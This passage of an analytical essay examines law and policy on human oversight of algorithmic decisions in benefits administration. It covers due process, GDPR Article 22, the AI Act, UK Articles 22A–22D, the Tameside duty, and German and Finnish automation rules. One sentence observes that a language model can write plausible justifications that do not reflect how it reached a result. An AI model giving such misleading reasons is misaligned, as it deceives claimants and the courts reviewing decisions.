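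Computer scientists use a similar phrase, "individual fairness", for almost the opposite idea. They mean a form of consistency, in which people who are similar in the relevant respects should get similar outcomes. Both ideas go back to Aristotle, who held that justice means treating like cases alike, and also that there are things about which "it is not possible to pronounce rightly in general terms" (in a translation that Binns quotes).

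In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) argues against using predictive algorithms in court. She says that law has drawn its credibility from carefully evaluating the particular person, whereas the authority of a prediction comes from facts about a population.

But officials generalise too. A clerk who believes the woman's story does so because it is coherent, as true stories usually are, or because other claimants have described the same mistake by a payroll office. Individual justice, as Binns defines it, requires the decision maker to disregard what earlier, similar cases have taught. A clerk who did that could not tell whether the story was likely. The Texas magistrates in the previous section also seem to have generalised, and quite crudely, since most of their decisions matched a short flow chart.

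By a strict standard of individual justice, then, officials fail along with models, and they may not learn from like cases. In a more modest version, which is easier to accept, the agency owes the woman a decision maker who will consider any relevant fact she raises, even if that decision maker then relies on experience to assess it. A model of the kind Binns describes can't do this, because it answers a fixed question from a fixed list of inputs, whereas a person can decide that something not on the list matters. This argument is close to the one about unforeseen cases, and language models weaken it in the same way.

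Some people will still feel that a decision about a person should be made by someone who can recognise what it means to that person. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) make a similar argument against the view that machines should replace officials because officials are so flawed. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This is a reason to value officials who attend to those considerations, but Lipsky's account of officials who process people in bulk suggests that many do not have time to.

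### Notice, reasons and someone who can respond

Citron's main argument concerns due process, the fair procedure that the US Constitution requires before government deprives someone of life, liberty or property. Courts treat many benefits granted by statute as property. The agency must first tell the person the issues, the evidence and how it will decide. It must then give them a chance to be heard by an impartial decision maker while the hearing can still make a difference.

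In her account, automated systems undermined both protections. Systems in California and Texas cut off people's benefits without warning, and the letters that did arrive often explained little. The systems in Texas and Colorado kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so even the agencies could not easily reconstruct the reasons for a decision. A later hearing does not fix this, because the claimant does not know which finding to dispute and the hearing officer tends to assume that the computer was right.

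Courts decide how much procedure to require by a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the government's interests, including cost. Citron argues that judges who apply this test one case at a time will undervalue examining software. Suppose an expert would charge $20,000 to examine the code, and an error in it has cost one claimant $500. No court would order the examination for her sake alone. But if the same error would cost 1,000 later claimants $500 each, correcting it saves them $500,000. The agency would pay the expert only once, whereas it would pay for an extra human hearing in every case.

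Citron therefore wants systems to record the facts and rules used at each step. She also wants hearing officers to learn that computers make mistakes, and to explain in detail how much they relied on a computer. These measures would help the woman even if a program made the first decision. If her letter read "claim made on day 41; no accepted reason recorded", she would at least know what to dispute.

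Huq accepts that Taylor's case raises real concerns. She had information that the database lacked, and human review revealed it. But he argues that a general right to human review has to be judged by its effects on everyone. Reviewers will miss some of the machine's errors and add errors of their own. He borrows the phrase "undue process" for extra procedure that leaves people worse off overall.

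Suppose a program refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and officials review them all. They reverse 30 of the 50 wrongful refusals, but they also approve 40 claims that the program correctly refused. The total number of errors rises from 50 to 60, as Huq fears, but the number of people denied money they are entitled to falls from 50 to 20. Whether the review did harm depends on how much worse it is to refuse someone who is entitled to the money than to pay someone who is not. Because officials review only refusals, every new error is an undue payment, and Huq also objects to this kind of imbalance.

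Huq also doubts that a human decision is always more dignified. An official in a crowded welfare office may judge a person in minutes, air their failings, or dislike them. Some people would rather deal with a machine. A defendant may find court procedure as baffling as an algorithm, and a second program may explain the first one's output better than an official could. The hope of mercy cannot support a right to a human decision either, since nobody is entitled to mercy. Huq's point about dignity rests on what he calls "plausible empirical assumptions", and the evidence he cites on hearings is mixed. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler linked the chance to be heard by an official with greater later compliance with the law, but other researchers have since challenged it.

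Huq proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his conclusion more broadly, as a right to better decisions from either people or machines. Adam-Prassl (2026) similarly argues in *The Right to a Human Decision* that the right in European data protection law has failed on every ground from accuracy to dignity. He proposes looking for other legal ways to foster human agency, because he thinks having a person in the loop is no longer enough.

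These objections weaken the case for human review as a universal remedy more than the case for notice and reasons. A program could read the woman's reply and answer it point by point, but it could not take responsibility for the answer. If an official upholds the refusal, she can question that official at a hearing and complain to a superior, but if a program upholds it, she needs some other person or body with the authority to change the result.

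### Conflicting aims at the counter

*When the State Meets the Street* (Zacka, 2017) draws on the eight months Zacka spent as a volunteer receptionist at an antipoverty agency in the north-eastern United States. On his first morning, at one of the busiest times of year for help with heating bills, the office had just stopped seeing people without appointments. A man dragging two screaming children shouted at him. Zacka thought of dropping everything to help, then of putting the man in his place, but said only that he was doing his job. That afternoon a case manager told him that a client had missed an appointment, and that she could use the time to see anyone without an appointment who he thought needed one.

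Zacka argues that even under a perfectly just law, officials must still use public money efficiently, treat people fairly, respond to individual needs and show respect. These demands conflict. An efficient use of money may be unfair, strict fairness limits how far an official can respond to someone's particular needs, and attention to one person slows the queue for everyone else. Legislators can settle some of these conflicts by rule, but settling all of them would mean prejudging cases they have not seen, so they leave much of the balancing to the officials closest to the case.

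Calo and Citron (2021) make a related argument about whole agencies in *The Automated Administrative State*. Legislatures gave agencies enormous power because their staff could respond expertly and nimbly to changing conditions. An agency that replaces this expertise with software weakens the case for giving it that power.

Zacka also argues that the job wears down the judgement it requires, which is a serious objection to relying on officials. Officials encounter more need than they can relieve, and many cope by narrowing their idea of the role. Some become indifferent, some think only of enforcing the rules, and some think only of caring for clients. Because this happens to honest, skilled and dedicated staff, an agency cannot prevent it just by hiring better people. Zacka's remedies include personal habits for coping with the strain, colleagues with different outlooks, and managers who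 keep several aims in view.

A democrat might object that the receptionist is unelected, and that the legislature could instead decide how far fairness should give way to speed and have a program apply that decision in every office. Zacka replies that this overestimates how far people can turn their values into formulas. His reply is convincing for the spare appointment, where need, patience and the length of the queue all mattered and changed from one afternoon to the next. It is less convincing for benefit amounts, which legislatures have long set by formula. Zacka himself excludes jobs such as toll collection from his account, because officials in them have so little discretion that machines have often replaced them.

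### What a more accurate algorithm would change

Suppose an agency had a program that read everything in the file, asked sensible questions, and almost never gave an answer that careful officials would agree was wrong. Aristotle's argument would lose most of its force, because it rests on the errors that general rules produce, and this program would make few. Hart's argument would still apply where careful officials disagree, because nobody can measure accuracy in those cases until someone with authority has chosen the right answer. The rule against fettering would also still apply as long as statutes give discretion to officials, because it does not depend on how often the policy is right.

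Under the strict form of individual justice, generalising is wrong however accurate it is. But officials generalise too, so their decisions would also be unjust.

The woman would still be entitled to notice and reasons, partly because she might be one of the few whom the program got wrong. The case for having an official review every refusal would be weaker. Suppose the program wrongly refused only 5 claims in 1,000, and the reviewers were as good as before. They would correct 3 of the wrongful refusals, but they would also approve about 42 claims that the program was right to refuse.

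More accurate predictions would affect Zacka's argument the least, because they do not settle how much speed an official should give up to be kind. His argument supports keeping people where those choices arise, such as at the reception desk, but gives much less reason to have them check a payment that a program has already calculated correctly.

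## The case for requiring both: human oversight in law

A legislature that worries about both arbitrary officials and rigid formulas can require an algorithm and an official in the same decision. The algorithm applies the same criteria to every claim, and the official checks for errors and for facts the designers did not foresee.

This argument assumes that algorithms and officials make different mistakes. If a clerk follows the program in ordinary claims and departs from it only when a letter contains something relevant, the agency's decisions stay mostly consistent and the woman who claimed on the 41st day gets her exception. The arrangement fails if the clerk follows the program in her case too, or departs from it in ordinary cases out of habit or mood. Legislators therefore rely on officials to recognise unusual cases.

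They have seldom given evidence that officials can do so. Green found that policymakers who called for human oversight appealed to human rights and dignity but rarely cited research showing that oversight protects either. When official documents did cite research on how people use algorithms, it was usually to warn that people rely on algorithms too much. The European Commission nevertheless described human oversight as "strictly necessary" when it proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021.

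Legislators may also require a person for reasons other than catching errors. A statute may give a power to an official personally, as the New South Wales law on garnishee orders did, and a claimant may need someone who can answer for the result. But most of the laws below try, in different ways, to make the official a real check on the software.

### Three forms of the requirement

Green collected 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance and papers about American risk scores. He sorted them by the principle each emphasised. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen insisted that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. The counts do not show how common each approach is worldwide. Ten of the fourteen documents about discretion concern risk scores in American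 criminal justice and child welfare, which Green included because they were controversial.

Restrictions on solely automated decisions vary in strength. Kenya, Argentina and South Africa prohibit such decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but give the people affected certain protections. Twelve of the laws and bills Green collected include a right to human review afterwards. Green objects that this relies on people the decision has already harmed to request a review, and many of them lack the knowledge or means to do so. He also points out that, read literally, the restrictions on solely automated decisions no longer apply if an agency adds a reviewer who approves everything.

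Defenders of a particular tool usually stress human discretion when they answer its critics. The county department that runs the Allegheny child welfare score stressed that supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions". Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, accepted that its score could be wrong and said staff should be encouraged to override it where appropriate. Two state supreme courts used similar reasoning when they allowed risk scores in sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin court acknowledged that COMPAS was imperfect but accepted its use because judges would exercise discretion over each defendant's score. This reasoning assumes that judges will notice when a score is wrong. The court also required the report given to judges to include written warnings about the score's limitations.

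Seven documents call for meaningful involvement to prevent rubber-stamping. None defined "meaningful" precisely, but Green drew three elements from them. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the output. An agency can grant authority by changing a job description, but reviewers need training and time to understand the system and read the whole file, which an agency with a long queue may not have.

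### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The best-known restriction on solely automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them, as refusing them a benefit does, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

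Under the three exceptions in Article 22, an organisation may automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency will normally rely on legislation instead. That legislation must contain suitable safeguards, so a claimant's protection depends heavily on what her parliament wrote. Some parliaments allow full automation only where the official would have had no discretion, an approach the next section discusses.

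Breaches can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links Article 22 to an €825 million fine for Uber.

The obvious weakness is the word "solely". The EU's Court of Justice addressed part of this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the lender was free to grant the loan.

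The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low enough score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice reasoned that SCHUFA's view would leave a gap in people's protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have no duty to.

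On this reasoning, a decision can count as automated even if a human step follows. An agency today would have a weak defence if it relied on someone like the Dutch student grants officer, who pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. But the judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another, and the court did not say how much influence is too much. A clerk who agrees with a program in 95% of cases may be deferring to it, or the program may be right in 95% of cases. A later section discusses whether the rate at which clerks override a program can show which explanation is correct.

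### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 restricts organisations that make decisions about people. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also places duties on the companies that supply the software. Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk uses include assessing eligibility for public benefits, examining asylum applications and selecting job applicants.

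The system must enable the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough independent checking. A separate article requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

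These provisions cover all three elements that Green identified, in more detail than the documents he surveyed, but they generally do not require a person to review each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. The provision on automation bias requires only awareness, and an official who knows about the bias can still give in to it.

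The Act's scope leaves out some of the systems that matter most in benefits administration. Its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so a conventional eligibility program may fall outside it. A system used for a listed purpose can also escape the high-risk category if it does not materially influence the decision, for example because it only does preparatory work. A system that profiles people cannot use that exemption. (Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.)

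Article 14 is not yet binding. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as these.

### Canada and the United States

Canada's federal government takes a different approach in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a 2019 instruction to departments. The directive covers any system that assists or replaces an official's judgement, so a department cannot avoid it by having a clerk sign the result. Before using a system, the department must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels based on how serious and lasting its effects could be.

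At the two lower levels, the system may decide cases without a person taking part in each one. At the two higher levels, the department must involve people in the process, and a person must make the final decision. Suppose a department used a program for late unemployment claims. If the assessment put the program at level two, it could refuse the woman's claim by itself, though the department would still owe her an explanation and a way to challenge the refusal. At level three, an official would have to make the final decision.

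This rule is more selective than a general requirement for human involvement, so it saves officials' time for serious decisions. But it sets the level for a whole system, which is a problem for the woman because her case is unusual among mostly routine ones. Under a level-two program, she gets a human decision maker only if she challenges the result.

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, part of the US president's office, issued a memorandum governing federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees it. Agencies had a year to adopt a set of minimum practices, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply unless a senior official grants a waiver.

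The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, and training for the staff who operate the system. Agencies must also provide human oversight suited to the use and, where appropriate, give people who suffer a bad result a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum lets agencies decide what oversight is suitable. It does not apply to the state courts that use bail scores or the county that runs the Allegheny tool. Because it is an instruction and not a statute, a later administration can withdraw it without Congress.

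In both countries, the agency must therefore assess and test an influential system even if an official takes every decision. Under British data protection law, much more depends on the official's role.

### The United Kingdom: Articles 22A to 22D

Britain kept Article 22 after it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have applied since 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator until the autumn, described the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*).

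Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. It does not define meaningful involvement, but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records in disability benefit claims. Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the person must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

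If a British agency's program refused the woman's claim and nobody looked at it, she would have all the rights in Article 22C, including the right to be told how the decision was made. She would have none of these rights if a clerk with real authority considered the program's recommendation and then refused the claim, even if the recommendation had largely decided the outcome. She would still have her other data protection rights and any ordinary right of appeal.

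So an agency can have officials review every case or only the cases of people who ask. In the previous section's example, officials reviewed all 1,000 of a program's refusals, 50 of them wrong, and left 60 errors. Suppose instead that officials review only contested refusals, and that 20 of the 50 wrongly refused claimants and 95 of the other 950 contest theirs. Reviewers of the same quality would correct 12 wrongful refusals and wrongly approve about 4 claims.

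| | Review every refusal | Review on request |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals that remain | 20 | 38 |
| Claims wrongly approved | 40 | 4 |
| Total errors | 60 | 42 |

Review on request produces fewer errors here because people are more likely to complain when they know that something has gone wrong, as the woman does about the payroll office's mistake. But 38 people still go without money they are owed, probably including those who could not follow the letter. In its draft guidance, the ICO warns that children, people with certain disabilities and people with precarious finances may be less able to understand or challenge an automated decision.

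### The regulator's draft guidance

The ICO published that draft on 31 March 2026. Its chapter *What is ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), reduces the law to three questions: whether the system is making a decision about a person, whether the decision is significant, and whether it is made without meaningful human involvement. The safeguards apply if all three answers are yes.

The ICO advises organisations to consider the questions together, because someone who misidentifies the decision will look for human involvement at the wrong point. In one of its examples, a hospital's system sorts arriving patients by urgency. If the system's classification sets the order without meaningful human involvement, the decision about who waits is automated, even if a doctor later examines every patient carefully. The same problem arises when an agency uses a score to choose which benefit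 claims its staff will investigate.

Legal commentary on the new rules is fairly consistent about what makes human involvement meaningful. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that involvement must be active and genuine, and the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have authority to change the outcome. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* similarly says the rules don't cover a decision if a person reviews it and has discretion to alter it, rather than rubber-stamping it.

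The ICO, however, lists consistency among the benefits of automation, because automated decisions rest on criteria an organisation can audit and improve, which "reduces the variability that may be exercised by human decision-makers". An agency that wants this benefit but also wants to stay outside Articles 22A to 22D has to give its clerks the power to change the result, which automation was supposed to limit.

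The two aims are compatible if clerks use their power to change an outcome only when a case really is different. But a clerk has the same authority whether he uses it to recognise the payroll office's mistake or because he distrusts people who claim late. A test based on authority can establish that a person had a say in the decision, but an agency would have to check separately that like cases still receive like decisions.

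The ICO also warns that profiling can lead organisations to judge people by broad classifications that do not reflect their circumstances. This risk supports the case for human judgement and is close to the idea of individual justice in the previous section, but the ICO treats it as something to manage, not an objection to all generalisation.

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely impact, cites a survey in which only 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO suggests that the overall figure is low because many organisations class their systems as "decision support" and keep some human involvement. In a separate survey of organisations that use AI, 84% said they checked its outputs, 67% said they did significant checking, and 2%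 reported no oversight.

These answers do not show how many systems would pass the legal test, because a person may check an output without having the authority, information or time to reject it. The meaning of "automated" also varies. Financial firms told the Bank of England that 55% of their uses of AI involved automated decision-making, but that only 2% were fully autonomous. Most of that 55% would presumably not count as automated under Article 22A. The ICO says that automation is already extensive in government, and a public register listed more than 100 algorithmic tools by November 2025, including tools for scoring the risk of Universal Credit claims and for detecting welfare fraud.

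The final guidance does not seem to have appeared. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May and scheduled the final version for "Winter 2026". According to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), a new body took over the ICO's functions on 30 September. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising published six weeks later, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. So agencies have been applying the new law for ten months with only a draft to explain it. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice, which is still to come.

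### The duty to know how reliable the system is

Article 22C doesn't apply when a clerk's involvement in a decision is meaningful, but the older rules of public law still do. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that one of these rules could fill part of the gap. (He is not the Huq who wrote *A Right to a Human Decision*.) English law requires a public authority to take reasonable steps to inform itself before it decides, and he argues that an authority that relies on an AI system must also inform itself about the system.

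The duty takes its name from *Tameside*, a 1976 House of Lords case. A newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped a plan to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. It then had very little time to select the next year's grammar school pupils, and teachers were threatening not to help. The Education Secretary, who had the power to intervene if the council was acting unreasonably, ordered it to go ahead with the original plan.

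Lord Diplock considered whether the minister, in making that order, had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to proceed, not whether its selection procedure was a good one. The order was unlawful because the minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection without the teachers.

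Samiul Huq applies the second question to software. He argues that if an AI system materially influences a decision, the authority should establish the facts of the case and also ask whether the system is suitable for that kind of decision and how reliable it is. How thoroughly the authority must inquire depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system.

For the woman's claim, the usual inquiry would cover what the payroll office told her and what she did next. The further inquiry would cover whether anyone had tested the program on late claims, and how often it recommended refusing people who turned out to have a good reason. A clerk could not find this out alone, but the agency could do so once and tell every clerk the answer, much as the Wisconsin court required warnings to accompany COMPAS scores. A clerk who knew that the program did badly on claims involving wrong advice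 would know to read those letters more carefully.

A program's mistakes spread further than a junior official's and are easier to test for, so there is more reason to measure a program's error rate before relying on its output. An authority might object, with some justification, that it has never had to do this for junior officials.

As Samiul Huq acknowledges, the duty is weaker than it may sound. In the Plantagenet Alliance's 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the court explained that it is mainly up to the authority to decide what to ask and how far to pursue it. The law does not require further inquiries just because they would have been sensible or desirable. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, a demanding test called *Wednesbury* unreasonableness. The missing information must be so central that its absence makes the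 decision irrational.

A later immigration case, *Balajigari* (2019), points slightly the other way. The Court of Appeal confirmed that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is for the authority to have the relevant information. That would favour closer inquiry into a system that advises on an open question than into one that counts days.

Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that the *Wednesbury* test is strict enough here. He argues that the duty to inquire should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where it threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Samiul Huq thinks the existing test is adequate. If an authority relies heavily on a system's recommendation, information about the system's reliability may become central to a rational decision, and the existing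 test would then require the authority to obtain it.

An authority that adopted all of a program's recommendations without knowing whether anybody had tested it would probably lose under either approach. The results would differ for an authority that had read the supplier's accuracy figures but never tried the program on its own cases. A court applying *Wednesbury* could easily find this imprudent but not irrational, while Craig's version would give the claimant a better chance.

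The argument is likely to matter in asylum decisions. The Home Office has introduced tools that summarise asylum interviews and help officials search for relevant policy. An official still decides each claim, so the safeguards in Article 22C are unlikely to apply. *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), published by the campaign group Open Rights Group, examines these tools under public law and the government's principles for AI. It finds no adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of decisions or how far they discriminate. An official who relies on a summary that omits a threat has not properly considered the claim, even if he was free to decide it differently.

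Samiul Huq proposes how judges should apply the duty, but an applicant would have to bring a case to find out whether they agree. She would first need to learn that a tool was involved, which is harder without the right to information in Article 22C. In a lecture, UK Supreme Court judge Sales (2025) discussed the ways judicial review is and is not yet suited to scrutinising AI and automated decisions. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights described the law on AI as "patchy and confused" and warned that some people harmed by AI will have no redress.

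Even a successful claim under *Tameside* would have a limited effect. The court would normally set the decision aside and send it back to the authority, which could investigate the system's reliability, find that it is wrong in one case in ten, and keep using it. The duty requires an authority to know how often its software is wrong but sets no maximum error rate.

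## The case for sorting decisions by type and holding the agency responsible

The *Tameside* duty requires the agency, rather than the clerk handling the case, to find out how reliable its software is. Two other proposals also rely less on human review of every case. Under the first, software makes decisions governed by rules, and people make those governed by standards. Under the second, Green's, an agency must justify an algorithm and win public approval before using it.

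Sorting is attractive mainly because it saves officials' time for the cases that need it. Suppose an agency gets 10,000 unemployment claims a year, 600 of them late, and its staff can spend five minutes on each. If a program handles the 9,400 on-time claims by itself, the same staff have about 83 minutes for each late one, long enough to read the woman's emails and telephone her old payroll office.

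### Germany's section 35a

Germany has sorted decisions in this way since January 2017. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act (reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) lets an agency issue a fully automated decision if another law permits it and the agency has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An agency has a margin of assessment when it, rather than a court, makes the final judgement on whether a legal condition is met. Examiners, for example, usually have this margin when they decide a candidate's mark.

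The German broadcasting fee fits these conditions well because it is a flat amount for each home. The provision that covers it, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets broadcasters issue fee notices automatically if doing so involves no discretion or margin of assessment.

A test of "good reason for delay" is harder to classify. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, explains that German law gives agencies a margin of assessment over legal conditions only in specific cases. In other cases the courts decide for themselves whether the condition is met. A German agency would therefore probably have no such margin over whether the woman's reason was good, so section 35a would not stop a legislature from letting a program decide. Yet two careful officials could disagree about her reason. Section 35a excludes from automation decisions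 on which the agency has the last word, but many other decisions also take judgement.

Social benefits come under a different provision, section 31a in Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *SGB X*, the federal employment agency's edition of the code on social procedure. An agency may automate a benefit decision if there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case, but it must still consider significant facts from the claimant that the automated process would not have collected. German tax law applies a similar test by treating anything a taxpayer writes in a designated free-text field as a reason for an official to look at the return. A field like this would have helped the woman who had to tick "none of these", although an agency would lose much of the time saved by automation if every claimant wrote something there.

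### Finland's 2023 law

Finland added rules on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in May 2023. As enacted, the rules let an agency automate a matter if it has established in advance that nothing in the matter needs case-by-case consideration. The agency may also have an official consider the parts that need it and then let a program complete the decision.

The program must follow rules that a person has written based on the law, which excludes statistical models that derive criteria from past cases. Someone who is refused must be able to ask the agency, free of charge, to reconsider, and a person must handle the request. A companion law requires the agency to document the process, test it, monitor it for errors and formally decide to put it into use.

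The table shows how the two general laws would apply to different parts of one late claim, assuming a German statute had authorised automation. The last row also assumes that the agency "may" pay an advance while a claimant waits.

| Part of the claim | Germany, section 35a | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the days between two agreed dates | A program may decide | A program may decide |
| Calculating the weekly amount from a formula | A program may decide | A program may decide, using rules a person wrote |
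| Choosing between two conflicting dates | Not clearly excluded | An official assesses the evidence first |
| Judging whether the reason for delay was good | Probably not excluded | An official judges the reason first |
| Deciding whether to pay an advance | An official must decide | An official decides first |

The Finnish test fits the woman's case better because it depends on whether her case needs individual consideration, not on whose view prevails in court. But the agency decides in advance which matters need such consideration. An agency that had never considered wrong advice from payroll offices might class all late claims as simple.

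Section 35a also applies to a decision as a whole. If the agency considers the advance in the same decision as the benefit, it can't fully automate either, though a program can still count the days for the official. The agency could avoid this by issuing two decisions, so what the law allows depends partly on how an agency divides its work.

### Judgement inside a fixed rule

Sorting assumes that someone can tell in advance which decisions need judgement. Covilla's example of a municipal food law suggests why this is difficult. If the health authority finds rotten fruit in a shop, it must close the shop, fine the owner or publicise the matter in the local newspaper. The choice between these penalties is plainly discretionary. But the official has already used judgement to decide that the fruit was rotten, because the law does not define "rotten".

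Now suppose the council replaces the three penalties with a fixed fine. A computer can apply this law once an inspector has typed "rotten" into a form, but the inspector still has to decide whether a bruised peach counts as rotten.

A 30-day deadline has the same weakness. The woman may say that her job ended on 3 March, while her employer's record says 28 February. A program that always uses the employer's date will count the days correctly from that date, but whoever wrote it has decided that employers are more reliable than claimants, which may be true on average but wrong in her case.

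*Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* (Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis, 2021) lists features of a case that call for more human control, including unstructured information, facts nobody could have known in advance, uncertainty about which law applies, and a conflict between rights or interests. Most of the listed features do not depend on whether the statute uses a rule. For example, a claim under a fixed deadline can have any of the first three. Agencies could therefore sort individual cases as they arrive, as well as types of decision, but a person or a program would have to identify the difficult ones. If a program does this, its mistakes will keep some people from ever reaching an official.

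### Discretion moves to the designers

Bovens and Zouridis argued that automation in the Dutch agencies they studied had moved discretion from the officials at the counter to the people who designed the systems and turned the law into code.

These designers decide, for example, whether to count weeks of unpaid sick leave when averaging a person's earnings. Suppose the law sets the weekly benefit at 60% of average weekly earnings over the last 26 weeks. The woman earned 500 a week for 20 of those weeks and took unpaid sick leave for the other six, so she earned 10,000 in total. Dividing that by 26 weeks gives an average of about 385 and a benefit of about 231. Dividing it by the 20 weeks she worked gives a benefit of 300.

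If the statute doesn't say how to treat unpaid leave, officials who calculate benefits by hand have to decide for themselves, and they may decide differently. A program's designer decides once for everyone, but may not notice the legal question. A designer who has the program divide by 26 because the database stores half-yearly totals has set a policy that no lawyer or politician considered. Mitrou and colleagues cite scholars who warn that decision-support systems can hide discretionary power in this way and so keep it from proper oversight.

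People other than designers also gain power. Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an institution and may strengthen managers' oversight. They also cite a Dutch study of subsidies in which the computer recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion the workers had used. A manager who relied on such records could easily conclude that workers no longer had discretion, when the records just didn't show it.

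Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, adds that the move is hard to reverse. An official at the counter could soften a rule for one person, but once the rule is in the system, softening it requires a redesign. Dedyaev gives the example of MiDAS, a Michigan unemployment fraud system that a later section describes. A single administrative decision started it, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

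Changes in the law can also cause problems for AI tools. Mitrou and colleagues describe a public body that tested an AI tool on housing benefit applications and abandoned it because the legislation changed too often. Its officials presumably had to learn the new rules as well, but an agency can tell them about an amendment the day it passes.

### Letting AI use discretion

Covilla argues that AI can be used even in some discretionary decisions if the law adapts three existing protections: the duty to examine a case with care, the duty to give reasons, and review by the courts. These protections would be stricter for decisions that affect people more. He notes that neither Spanish law nor the EU's AI Act prohibits such use, and that Estonia considered a bill to allow it, with internal guidelines specifying the alternatives open to the program, but the bill lapsed for political reasons.

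His argument is most convincing for discretion that depends on finding patterns. One of his examples is choosing which fruit sellers to inspect. Officials already do this by guessing where problems are likely, and an algorithm may guess better. An inspector will still look at the fruit. Whether it was reasonable to trust a payroll office for six weeks is a different kind of question, because the answer can't be found in past records.

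Suppose an agency nevertheless used a language model for late claims and adapted the duties as Covilla suggests. To meet the duty of care, the agency would have to make sure that the model received the claimant's emails and that someone had tested it on claims like hers. To give reasons, the agency would have to tell her why trusting the payroll office was unreasonable. A court could then compare those reasons with the evidence. But a model can write a plausible justification that has little to do with how it reached the result.

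The Bavarian government recently put a bill to the state parliament, the *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2026), that would let state and local authorities issue fully automated decisions without meeting either condition in section 35a, and use AI in their procedures unless other law forbids it. The association of Bavaria's administrative judges (Verband der Bayerischen Verwaltungsrichter und Verwaltungsrichterinnen, 2026) objected that a system based on probabilities might be unable to weigh an individual case or give the reasons the law requires. It also asked which considerations a court should review if nobody can tell how the AI reached its result.

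The parliament passed the bill, according to the weekly Bayerische Staatszeitung. The minister Florian Herrmann suggested starting with grants, public contracts, admission to markets and simple building permits. He argued that AI would base decisions on broader knowledge, and that human decisions also fail in court. Horst Arnold, a Social Democrat, predicted a large number of lawsuits that would only move the bureaucracy to the courts.

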